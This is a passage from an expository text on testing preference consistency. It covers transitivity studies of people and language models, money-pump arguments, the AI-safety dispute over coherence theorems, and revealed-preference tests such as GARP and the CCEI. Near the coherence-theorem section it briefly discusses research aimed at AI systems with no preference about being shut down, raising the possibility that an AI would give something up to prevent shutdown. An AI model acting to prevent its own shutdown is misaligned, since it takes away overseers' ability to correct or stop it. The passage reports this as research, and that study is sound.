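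Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, replied that the triangle inequality can miss cycles completely. Suppose a person answers all three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 she makes the opposite three choices, so every round is a cycle. But she makes each of the first three choices 66% of the time, which adds up to 1.98, so she passes. To distinguish her from the professor, a tester has to look at which answers occur together in a round.

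The reanalysis also treated a person's repeated choices as independent draws, but Birnbaum found that they weren't independent. For 15 of the 18 students in the new experiment, rounds close together in time agreed more than rounds far apart, so their preferences apparently drifted. This makes the significance levels less trustworthy, but it doesn't rule out a mixture of rankings.

Birnbaum prefers a model in which a person has one set of true preferences during each round and makes occasional errors. The tester asks each question twice per round to estimate the error rate. If a person chooses against their true preference with probability e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so 18% reversals imply an error rate of 10%. A tester who ignored these errors would report violations of transitivity that were due only to error. Birnbaum and Gutierrez applied this model to 327 people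 choosing among gambles like Tversky's and estimated that about 1% were truly intransitive on the triple they analysed.

The two sides therefore disagree much more about method than about how people choose. Birnbaum accepts that there is very little evidence for the cycles Tversky described, but suspects that a few were real. A good candidate is one student in the new experiment, who chose c over d 80% of the time, b over c 85%, a over b 90%, and yet d over a 80%, as Tversky's rule predicts. The student gave all four answers together in 12 of 20 rounds. Birnbaum calculates that independent draws from transitive rankings would do this with a probability of only 0.008, though he notes that there were five sets of four gambles in which to find such a pattern.

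Other researchers have also had trouble reproducing the effect. Ranyard and Taylor write in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky's result but later work cast doubt on it. *Risky decision making* also reports that recent attempts did not find his pattern. People's choices vary a great deal, but cycles that survive a careful analysis seem to be rare, at least for simple gambles.

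### Gambles and moral trade-offs for language models

Testers can often read a language model's probability for each answer directly, instead of estimating it from 20 responses by a tired person. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, did this for 20 models with public weights. They used five sets of gambles from human experiments, three of them Tversky's, and varied the wording, the temperature and whether the model could see its ten previous choices. They report substantial and systematic violations of transitivity in many of the models, some of which resemble human violations.

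A tester can make a cyclic model pass the triangle inequality by raising the temperature, which adds randomness to its answers. Raising it from 1 to 2 replaces the odds between two answers with their square root. Suppose a model favours x over y, y over z and z over x, each with a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1. The odds are 4 to 1, and no mixture of rankings fits. At temperature 2 the odds are 2 to 1, so each probability is 2/3 and a mixture of three equally likely rankings fits exactly. The model's logits still form the same cycle, and the majority test gives the same verdict at every temperature.

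In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested moral trade-offs. They showed each model short descriptions of two violations, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats and a professor marking down a student he dislikes, and asked which was morally worse. The violations covered seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being. They were sorted by severity into six blocks, each with one violation of each principle. Each model judged all 21 pairs in a block, then judged them again with the two descriptions in the opposite order. This gave 12 sets of choices per model, with 35 triples in each.

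For each set, Wasson and her co-authors checked whether one ranking matched the model's majority leanings, whether one ranking matched them with at least 90% probability on every pair, and whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduced the probabilities:

| Model | One ranking, by majority | One ranking, at 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
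| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

In the majority result, these models' choices fit a ranking in 36 of 60 sets, compared with about one in 400 expected from coin flips. Many of the failures were small, with only one or two cyclic triples out of 35.

However, reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. In Gemini's fourth block, it moved physical care and sanctity from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and authority and loyalty from the bottom to the top. A model that always picks the first description will be perfectly transitive if the tester always shows the principles in the same sequence. Its ranking will flip when the tester reverses the order. Some of the 36 passes may therefore reflect the position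 of the descriptions more than the models' moral preferences.

Order doesn't explain every cycle. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both had a cycle among the same three descriptions, whichever description came first: an employee interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy comparing a woman to her overweight bulldog, and a former general vowing never to buy American products. With 35 possible triples, two models from different companies are unlikely to have had a cycle in the same one by chance.

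All five models ran with reasoning switched off, because the method reads the first token of the answer, so the result doesn't show how they would choose after thinking. The kind of question probably matters too, since the models that Buchanan and Foster tested on portfolios also answered in one token and rarely cycled.

### What averaging hides

Researchers often average a model's answers over many versions of a question before they look for a ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four ranked harm to physical well-being as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini's average fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 sets did on its own.

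The averaged ranking appeared in none of the separate sets for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Wasson and her co-authors say the same of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show its averaged ranking in the fourth block, in both orders.

This kind of improvement is mathematically likely. The average of several mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings, so averaging can turn a failure on this test into a pass but never the reverse. On the majority test, averaging can turn a failure into a pass or a pass into a failure. Suppose the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The majority choices fit the ranking xyz in the first set and yzx in the second. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so the majority choices now form a cycle, with x chosen over y, y over z and z over x.

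Averaging over the two orders makes sense because the order is irrelevant and the aim is to cancel its effect, but averaging over the six blocks is harder to justify because they contain different acts. Human raters also judged the violations of physical care to be more severe than the disloyal acts in every block, so the shared ranking may partly reflect how bad the particular examples were.

### One ranking or several?

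Chawla and colleagues, who argued for a mixture of rankings, asked models four kinds of question: which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. For each triple, they measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They compared the average shortfall with those from 1,000 simulations of a single noisy ranking fitted to the same data, and the real shortfall was usually larger. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. These choices form a cycle, but a shortfall can also occur without one, as the example of the traveller choosing between Paris and Rome shows.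 Several of the models reasoned before answering, so one-token answers can't fully explain the inconsistency.

Some of the separate rankings in the fitted mixtures are easy to interpret. In pooled human answers to the car dilemmas, the most common ranking favoured children and pregnant women, and the next most common favoured doctors and executives. Other rankings look more like mistakes than different values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one.

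The mixture also leaves some of the inconsistency unexplained. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture effectively contained only one ranking. One was Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, yet its answers broke the strong condition by more than noise would predict, even with wording and order held fixed. Chawla and his co-authors acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across questions.

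Chawla and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Wasson and colleagues, who found that a single ranking fitted far more often than a mixture. Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "random utility", which Wasson's paper uses for a mixture of rankings and Chawla's uses for a single noisy ranking. The tests also differ in how much error they allow. Wasson's majority test lets a model depart from its ranking almost half the time, but her mixture test allows no errors. A model that picks x over y and y over z 99% of the time must pick x over z at least 98% of the time to pass the mixture test, so it fails at 95%. Chawla's mixture allows random errors within each ranking. The counts of 36 and 13 therefore don't show that one ranking describes these models better than several.

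### Language models as judges

Cycles cause a practical problem when developers use one language model to judge the answers of others. To rank several models with few comparisons, developers can have the judge compare each of them with the same baseline model. If the judge's preferences run in a circle, the ranking can depend on which model is the baseline. Suppose the judge prefers A's answers to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. With B as the baseline, A wins and C loses, so the ranking is A, B, C. With C as the baseline it is B, C, A, and with A as the baseline it is C, A, B.

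Chawla and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yi Xu and co-authors, which found that judge models had non-transitive preferences and that the resulting rankings depended on the baseline. Comparing every pair removes this dependence, but most leaderboards then reduce the results to one score per model. This assumes that there is a single underlying ranking, measured with noise, and it hides any cycles.

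### What a failure shows when the agent may be a blend

A majority cycle rules out a single noisy ranking but not a mixture of rankings. If the three probabilities add up to more than 2, by more than chance would explain, then no fixed mixture of error-free rankings can explain the choices either. Even then, each answer might come from a sensible ranking if the question influences which ranking the agent uses. For example, the agent may focus on quality when two prices are similar and on price when they are very different.

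Birnbaum's remedy for people was to compare answers given in the same round, but it doesn't carry over directly to language models. When an evaluator asks each question in a fresh session, the answers are independent, so there are no rounds to examine and the only evidence is the separate choice probabilities. Birnbaum's worry about drifting preferences also doesn't apply to these independent answers, as long as the model and the prompt stay the same.

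The bank choosing an AI agent to manage portfolios needs to know when the agent switches between rankings. Suppose the agent follows the three rankings xyz, yzx and zxy equally often. If it draws a new ranking for every answer, a client who asks about all three pairs will get a cycle one time in three (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other). That is more often than if the agent flipped a coin for each answer, and a client who trades on such answers can lose money by trading round the cycle. If the agent instead draws one ranking at the start of a conversation and keeps to it, the client will never see a cycle. Both versions choose x over y two times in three, so an evaluator who asks each question in a fresh session can't distinguish them. The evaluator has to ask about all three pairs within one conversation, and repeat this over many conversations.

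## Money pumps: from inconsistent preferences to a sure loss

An agent whose preferences run in a circle can lose money by acting on them. The standard demonstration is the *money pump*, a sequence of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less of something it values and nothing in return. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, and some use more elaborate pumps to defend completeness and the other conditions of expected utility. The argument against cycles is fairly strong. AI safety researchers have relied on the much weaker argument for completeness to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

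### Three trades and three premises

The first published example, from 1955, is about academic jobs. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it with three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the more prestigious post pays only a little less. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is enough to outweigh the prestige. Suppose she holds A, and the dean charges a dollar for each swap:

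| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

She now has the contract she started with and $3 less, and the dean can begin again. This works only if three things are true of her:

- Her preferences are strict. If she were indifferent between two contracts, she would have no reason to pay for a swap.
- Each preference is strong enough that she will pay a dollar to act on it.
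- She judges each trade by itself, without thinking about the next one.

If a dollar is too high a fee, a smaller one will often work. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that there may be no fee small enough. A trader could instead ask for a small chance of paying a dollar, but the essay replies that a physical method must produce that chance, so arbitrarily small chances may not exist either. This is a fair objection to the claim that every possible cycle can be pumped, but in practice it applies only to agents whose preferences are too weak to be worth a cent, or even a small chance of losing one.

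### An agent that looks ahead

The third premise is the easiest to deny. In 1986 Frederic Schick pointed out that an agent who sees the whole series of trades coming need not accept them all. We can find where she would stop by *backward induction*, which means reasoning from the last trade to the first. If she reaches the third trade, she will swap B for A. Accepting the second trade therefore leaves her with A and $3 less, while refusing it leaves her with C and $1 less. She prefers C with $1 less, so she will refuse the second trade. She therefore accepts the first trade and stops there, having paid $1 to replace A with C, which she prefers.

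A convincing money pump has to work on an agent like this. As Rabinowicz describes such arguments, the exploiter knows no more than the agent, so ignorance can't explain the agent's loss.

Rabinowicz's own solution, from 2000, was to repeat any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in total. If the candidate refuses to swap C for B, the dean offers B again, and this time she accepts because no further offers will follow. Working backwards, she finds that she will end up with A and lose $3 if she accepts the first offer, or end up with B and lose $2 if she refuses it. She prefers the first outcome, so she accepts all three trades. However, this reasoning assumes that she would still choose rationally after making an irrational choice, and someone who has just made one mistake might reasonably expect to make another.

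In 2020 Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published a pump that avoids this assumption. The candidate holds A, and the dean makes up to three offers:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps A and pays $1 | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | She gets B | The dean makes offer 3 |
| 3 | She gets C | She keeps A for free |

At offer 3 she would take C, because she prefers it to A. At offer 2 she would then be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At offer 1 she is therefore choosing between B and A minus a dollar, so she pays the dollar and keeps A. She has paid the dean to stop making offers, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three. Each choice she would make under backward induction ends the series, so she never has to predict what she would do after a mistake. Gustafsson also chains such pumps until the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

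Paying the dollar is sensible, given what the candidate knows she would do next. Gustafsson criticises the preferences that make it sensible.

### Sticking to a plan

The candidate could try to escape the pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer, a strategy Edward McClennen called *resolute choice*. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions and rejects them all as defences of cyclic preferences. If she still prefers C to A at offer 3, keeping to her plan means acting against her own preference. If making the plan changes her preferences, she no longer has the cycle, and the argument has succeeded. Binding herself to the plan would require an option that the original problem didn't include, and the designer of the pump can make that option too expensive to use.

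She might also care about sticking to plans, or about not being pumped, for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because by offer 3 her reasons for making the plan no longer apply. He also warns against letting the description of an outcome include anything the agent might care about, since any sequence of choices could then count as rational.

These objections concern what is rational. A programmer could still build an agent that follows its plans regardless of what it later prefers, and that agent would keep both A and its dollar. But it would do so by overriding its cyclic preferences, so its success hardly counts in favour of having them.

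### Options the agent can't rank

Completeness is harder to defend with a money pump. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson discusses a person who can't rank a career in law (A) against a career as a clarinettist (B). She prefers A to A-minus, the same law career with $1,000 less pay, but can't rank B against either. She isn't indifferent between A and B, because if she were, a $1,000 pay cut in law would make her prefer the clarinet.

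Suppose she trades A for B and then B for A-minus. Neither trade goes against her preferences, yet she has lost $1,000. She need not make both trades, though. If she stops at B, the exploiter has only swapped one career for the other.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed preventing the loss with a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one already turned down. After giving up A, she refuses A-minus and keeps B. The policy doesn't make her act against a preference, since she never preferred A-minus to B.

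Thornley argues that this holds for any agent that foresees the offers and whose strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the policy now rules out Y, which is worse than X, and leaves only Z. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity Z would be worse than X too. Both available options would be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this wouldn't have turned down X.

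Gustafsson agrees that the two-trade pump fails, but for a different reason. He thinks a cautious agent would refuse the first trade, because it could lead to something worse than A and to nothing better. He then designs a pump that exploits this caution. The person holds A and receives these offers:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with $1,000 less | She receives offer 2 |
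| 2 | A with $2,000 less | She receives offer 3 |
| 3 | B | She makes a final choice between A and B with $1,000 less |

She can't rank the two options in the final choice, so she might take either. At offer 3, refusing could leave her with B minus $1,000 and can't get her anything she prefers to B, so a cautious person takes B. At offer 2, she is choosing between A minus $2,000 and B, and again might take either. At offer 1, refusing could therefore leave her with A minus $2,000 and can't get her anything she prefers to A minus $1,000, so she pays $1,000 to keep A.

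An agent with Thornley's policy avoids the money pump. Once it has refused B, it won't accept B with $1,000 less, so it takes A in the final choice. It also won't give up $2,000 after refusing to give up $1,000. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B, and the agent has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson replies that only the options the agent can still reach should matter, not the offers it has already refused. He holds that the agent should be cautious even if it is certain how it will make the final choice, because choosing the other way wouldn't be irrational. This is hard to accept as a prediction about machines, because a program that reliably follows the policy risks nothing by refusing the first offer.

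### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley's policy matters because AI safety researchers have often argued that advanced AI systems will be representable as maximising expected utility. They say that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented this way, and that advanced AI systems won't pursue such strategies. A strategy is dominated, in this sense, if the agent prefers the result of another available strategy.

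Thornley examined the theorems people cite for the claim that inconsistent preferences lead to a sure loss, and concluded that none of them shows it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Leonard Savage link axioms to an expected-utility representation, but do not involve losses. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences.

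The *complete class theorem* comes closest. By this theorem, a policy for choosing actions in response to observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to prove.

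Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the argument, replied that money pumps can fill the gap. If the agent's preferences form a cycle, he would charge it a penny for each step around the cycle. If it can't rank two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a pump. He also said that a rock avoids domination only because it has no preferences, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful agent that avoids domination without maximising expected utility.

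Thornley replied that the penny pump establishes only *acyclicity*, the absence of cycles, and that transitivity requires more. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but can't rank A against C. Its preferences contain no cycle, but they are intransitive. A critic suggested pumping this agent by letting it choose between A and C and, if it picks C, charging it a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. But an agent that looks ahead will see that picking C leads to paying two cents for A, so it will pick A at the start.

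If the agent is instead indifferent between A and C, a small bonus is enough to make it trade A for C. Starting from C, an agent that takes trades one at a time would pay $1 for B and $1 for A, then accept 50 cents to go back to C, losing $1.50 per round. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, so it doesn't apply when the agent has no ranking between A and C.

Thornley is right about the theorems, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't supply a money pump against incomplete preferences that works on an agent with foresight and a memory of its refusals. Critics can still object that such an agent avoids dominated strategies only under extra assumptions, since it has to remember what it has refused and predict future offers.

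A simpler rule would be to trade only for something strictly better. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley objects that this rule misses free gains. Suppose an agent can swap A for B and then B for an improved version of A. If it doesn't strictly prefer B to A, the rule prevents the first swap, so the agent keeps the original A.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that a rule similar to Thornley's protects agents with incomplete preferences from sure losses, even under uncertainty. John Wentworth, who has argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, responded with a more serious objection. He argued that such an agent in effect picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete.

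Petersen answered that a single choice doesn't reveal a complete ranking. Suppose an agent can't rank A against B, and picks B. An observer who concludes that the agent is indifferent will predict that it would always choose a slightly improved B over A. But the agent still can't rank those two, and might choose A. Wentworth's description may fit an agent carrying out one plan, but it doesn't predict what the agent will do when it faces new options.

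The disagreement matters for AI safety. Thornley wants to build AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down, so that they won't give anything up to prevent shutdown. Wentworth asks whether that lack of preference would show in the system's behaviour.

### What a loss or an escape reveals

Money-pump arguments infer a fault in an agent's preferences from the bad choices those preferences lead to. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) compares this to recognising a corrupt tree by its fruit. An observer who sees an agent lose money must draw this inference carefully, because the agent may not have known which offers were coming, or its choices may vary.

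The earlier agent, which draws one of three transitive rankings at random for each answer, accepts each swap round the cycle two times in three, provided the fee is too small to affect its choice. If a trader repeats every refused offer, each swap takes 1.5 offers on average, so the agent loses $3 for every 4.5 offers. An agent that flips a coin would lose $3 for every six offers.

An escape is even harder to interpret, because the agent may have transitive preferences, or it may have looked ahead, stuck to a plan or refused every trade out of habit. Gustafsson cites a finding that people don't let themselves be pumped continuously. He doesn't count this against money-pump arguments, because people who change their preferences to avoid a loss have learned the arguments' lesson. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) trained language models to resist a trader betting against their probabilities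 and found a related problem. Its measure of exploitability couldn't distinguish coherent models from confident but degenerate ones.

The bank's evaluator can rule out some of these explanations by showing the agent the full list of offers at the start, letting it walk away for free at any point, and repeating the series many times. She should also ask about each pair of options separately. If the agent's separate answers form a cycle but it keeps its money in the series, foresight or a plan is probably protecting it. It might still lose money to a client or trader who doesn't announce the next offer.

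### Pumping language models

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper applied these ideas to language models in 2025. Andrews reports that they found a trader could exploit the models' intransitive preferences with money pumps and their incoherent probabilities with Dutch books. They also proposed a way to repair the models' answers after they are produced, without retraining.

How often a trader would find a cycle depends on the model. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that they generally satisfied transitivity. Only versions tuned for chat or for following instructions, which are closer to what a bank would use, violated it. Inconsistent probabilities can also be exploited, though the profit may be small. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), bets against one model's stock forecasts guaranteed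 an average profit of about 0.2% of the amount staked.

If a model's answers to separate questions form a preference cycle, a money pump would work on it, provided it takes offers one at a time and pays the fee. The model might avoid the loss if it saw the whole series of offers and could reason about them, so an evaluator has to test that case directly.

Repairing a cycle also involves a choice that coherence can't make. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle:

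| Preference reversed | Repaired ranking |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

All three rankings prevent the money pump, but each puts a different option first. If the options are investment funds, whoever designs the repair also decides which fund the client gets.

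## Revealed preference: choices from budgets

A buyer who chooses one bundle ranks it above everything else they could have afforded, so a few dozen purchases at different prices can test an agent's preferences quite thoroughly. Economists have worked on such tests since the 1930s and have applied them to shoppers, students and worms. Large language models score very well on the standard version, but so does any agent that always spends half its money on each good.

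### What a purchase reveals

Suppose an agent has $9 a week to spend on rice and beans. In the first week, rice costs $2 a kilo and beans cost $1, and the agent buys 4 kilos of rice and 1 of beans, or (4, 1) for short. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and it buys (1, 4).

| | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: rice $2, beans $1 | $9 (bought) | $6 |
| Week 2: rice $1, beans $2 | $6 | $9 (bought) |

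In week 1, the agent could have bought (1, 4) for $6 and spent the other $3 on three more kilos of beans. It chose (4, 1) over that larger bundle, (1, 7). If it prefers more food to less, it must strictly prefer (4, 1) to (1, 4). By the same reasoning, its purchase in week 2 shows that it strictly prefers (1, 4) to (4, 1), and no ranking allows both preferences.

This argument assumes that the agent's preferences stayed the same and that it always wants more. If the agent had no use for the $3 it could have saved, it might be indifferent between the two bundles, and the purchases wouldn't conflict.

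### From the weak axiom to GARP

An agent *directly reveals* a preference for the bundle it buys over any other bundle that costs the same or less at that week's prices. Economists have built three axioms on this idea:

- The *weak axiom*, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938: if an agent directly reveals a preference for one bundle over a different one, it never directly reveals the opposite preference.
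- The *strong axiom*, which Hendrik Houthakker added in 1950: no chain of directly revealed preferences, however long, leads from a bundle to a different one and back again.
- The *generalized axiom* (GARP), which Hal Varian formulated in 1982 from earlier work by Sydney Afriat: no such chain leads back to a bundle that was strictly cheaper than the one the agent bought.

The rice and beans purchases violate all three. To see why chains matter, add lentils and suppose that an agent has $2 a week and buys a single kilo of food each time:

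| | Rice | Beans | Lentils | Buys | Could have bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | Rice | Beans |
| Week 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | Beans | Lentils |
| Week 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | Lentils | Rice |

No two of these purchases contradict each other, so the agent satisfies the weak axiom. But together they reveal a preference for rice over beans, beans over lentils and lentils over rice, which violates the strong axiom and GARP. With only two goods, checking pairs of purchases is enough to find any violation of the strong axiom.

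The strong axiom is too strict for an agent that is sometimes indifferent. Suppose two brands of rice cost the same, and a shopper who can't tell them apart buys one brand this week and the other next week. These choices violate the strong axiom because the shopper could have afforded either brand both times, but they satisfy GARP because neither brand was cheaper.

A program can check GARP in three steps:

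1. Work out what every purchased bundle would have cost at every set of prices, and record each directly revealed preference.
2. Close the relation under chains: if the agent reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z, record a preference for x over z, and continue until there is nothing to add.
3. Look for a pair in which the agent reveals a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain, but bought y when x was strictly cheaper.

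For 25 purchases, a standard method for the second step needs only 25³ = 15,625 simple checks.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 Afriat proved that GARP captures everything that utility maximisation implies about such purchases. Write xₜ for the bundle an agent buys in week t, pₜ for that week's prices, and pₜ·xₛ for the cost of bundle xₛ at those prices. For any finite set of purchases, three statements are equivalent:

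- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers Uₜ and λₜ > 0, one of each for every week, such that for every pair of weeks s and t

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function assigns every purchase at least as much utility as anything else the agent could have afforded that week.

The inequalities in the middle are the *Afriat inequalities*. Uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought in week t, and λₜ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to the agent in that week. If another bundle would have cost $3 less, its utility must fall short of Uₜ by at least three dollars' worth. For the original purchases of rice and beans, this gives

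U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁.

Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Now suppose that in week 2 the agent had bought (5, 2) instead, which also costs $9. It could have afforded (4, 1) that week, but in week 1 it couldn't have afforded (5, 2), which would have cost $12. The second inequality becomes U₂ ≤ U₁ + 3λ₁, and the numbers U₁ = 9, U₂ = 12 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy both. They also give us a utility function for r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans:

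u(r, b) = the smaller of 2r + b and r + 2b + 3.

In week 1, 2r + b is at most 9 for every bundle the agent could afford, so no affordable bundle has a utility above 9, and (4, 1) has a utility of exactly 9. In week 2, r + 2b + 3 is at most 12 for every affordable bundle, so utility is at most 12, and (5, 2) reaches that limit. Each purchase therefore has the highest utility available that week.

The same construction works for any number of purchases. Each week contributes one expression, Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ), and the utility of a bundle x is the smallest of them. We still have to show that suitable numbers Uₜ and λₜ exist whenever GARP holds. Leaving ties aside, GARP lets us order the purchases from best to worst so that the agent never bought a bundle when it could have afforded one higher on the list. We give the best purchase any utility and any positive λ. Then we work down the list,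 giving each purchase a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities of the purchases above it and a λ large enough to satisfy its own inequalities. A large enough λ always exists, because every bundle higher on the list cost more than the agent's budget at that week's prices.

The converse is easier to prove. If an agent maximises an increasing utility function, utility can't rise along a chain of revealed preferences. A violation of GARP would require the last bundle in a chain to have strictly higher utility than the first, so the agent's choices must satisfy GARP.

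The theorem doesn't require the evaluator to guess a formula for the agent's utility. But if any increasing utility function fits the purchases, a concave one does too, so the evaluator can't tell from purchases on ordinary budgets whether a concave function correctly represents the agent's preferences.

### Measuring how badly an agent fails

GARP is an exact test, and according to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), rich data on individuals almost always contain some violations. Researchers therefore usually report the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973. They leave the purchases unchanged but shrink every budget to a fraction e of its size when deciding what else the agent could have afforded. The CCEI is the largest e at which the violations vanish. In the original example, the agent spent $9 each week when the alternative bundle cost $6, so the violation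 disappears when e falls to 6/9, giving a CCEI of about 0.67.

The *money pump index*, which Federico Echenique, SangMok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced in 2011, measures how much a trader could gain from the conflict. A trader who could buy at both sets of prices would get each bundle for $6 and sell it to the agent for $9. The trader would make $6 on the two bundles and the agent would spend $18, so the index is 6/18, or about 0.33.

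The CCEI does not detect GARP violations that depend on an exact tie in cost. Suppose the agent buys (4, 1) in week 1 and (3, 3) in week 2. Both bundles cost $9 in week 1, so the agent could have bought (3, 3) then. In week 2, (3, 3) still costs $9 and (4, 1) costs $3 less, so the agent violates GARP. But shrinking the week 1 budget by any amount makes (3, 3) unaffordable and removes the violation. The CCEI is therefore 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent agent.

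The money pump index does detect this violation, with a value of 3/18, or about 0.17. However, the index can change abruptly. If the agent buys 10 grams more rice and 5 grams less beans in week 2, that bundle would have cost $9.015 at week 1 prices. The violation then disappears, and the index falls from 0.17 to 0.

Andrews points out both problems and proves that an evaluator can avoid the first by drawing each set of prices at random from a continuous distribution. Exact ties then have zero probability, provided the agent spends its whole budget and its answer to each question depends only on that question's prices and income. For a language model, the second condition means asking each question in a fresh session.

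### What does a CCEI of 0.8 mean?

Many papers describe an agent with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste means paying more than necessary for the same thing, and that it is unclear what "the same thing" could be when no utility function fits the agent's choices.

One way to measure the inconsistency is by how much the consumer could have saved on the same bundles. In the rice and beans example, buying each bundle in the other week would have saved $6 out of $18, or one third, which is also one minus the CCEI. The two measures agree here only because the two weeks are mirror images. In one of Echenique's examples, an agent buys two bundles at different prices, for $1 each. At the prices of the other purchase, the first bundle would have cost 80 cents and the second 50 cents, so swapping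 them would have saved 70 cents out of $2, or 35%. The CCEI is 0.8, which implies only 20%, because the conflict needs both revealed preferences and shrinking the budgets by 20% is enough to break one of them.

Echenique prefers a more careful reading, which he credits to Afriat and to a note by Matthew Polisson and John Quah. If the CCEI is 0.8, there is some utility function for which the agent could never have saved more than 20% on a purchase and still reached the same utility. For any utility function, there is at least one purchase on which the agent could have saved 20%, or as close to it as we like. One minus the CCEI is therefore the share of spending wasted on the agent's worst purchase, under the most favourable assumption about what the agent wants. In the rice and beans example, one such assumption is that utility is the smaller of 2r + b and r + 2b. Each purchase then has a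 utility of 6, which the agent could have had for $6 by buying 2 kilos of rice and 2 kilos of beans.

*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index on similar grounds. Afriat first used the idea for firms, where inefficiency clearly means spending more than necessary to produce a given output. The paper extends that intuition to consumers.

This reading doesn't answer Echenique's other objection, that the index can be a poor guide to who is more consistent. He imagines two shoppers who each switch between two sets of tastes, spending 10% of the budget on the first good under one and 90% under the other. Alice uses the second set in one week out of ten, and Bob uses it every other week. Both score 0.8, because the index depends on the worst conflict, not the number of conflicts. The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest group of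 purchases that are consistent with one another. Alice scores nine out of ten on it and Bob scores five, but it doesn't measure how severe the conflicts are. An evaluator can easily report both indices.

### Could random choices have passed?

A perfect score means little if an agent choosing at random would probably get one too. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed checking this by simulating agents that pick a random point on each budget line.

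The rice and beans test is weak by this standard. The two budget lines cross at (3, 3). To violate GARP, an agent must buy at least 3 kilos of rice in week 1, when it can afford up to 4.5, and no more than 3 in week 2, when it can afford up to 9. Each condition holds on a third of that week's budget line, so an agent choosing at random would fail only one time in nine. If only income changed between the weeks, the budget lines wouldn't cross and no agent could fail.

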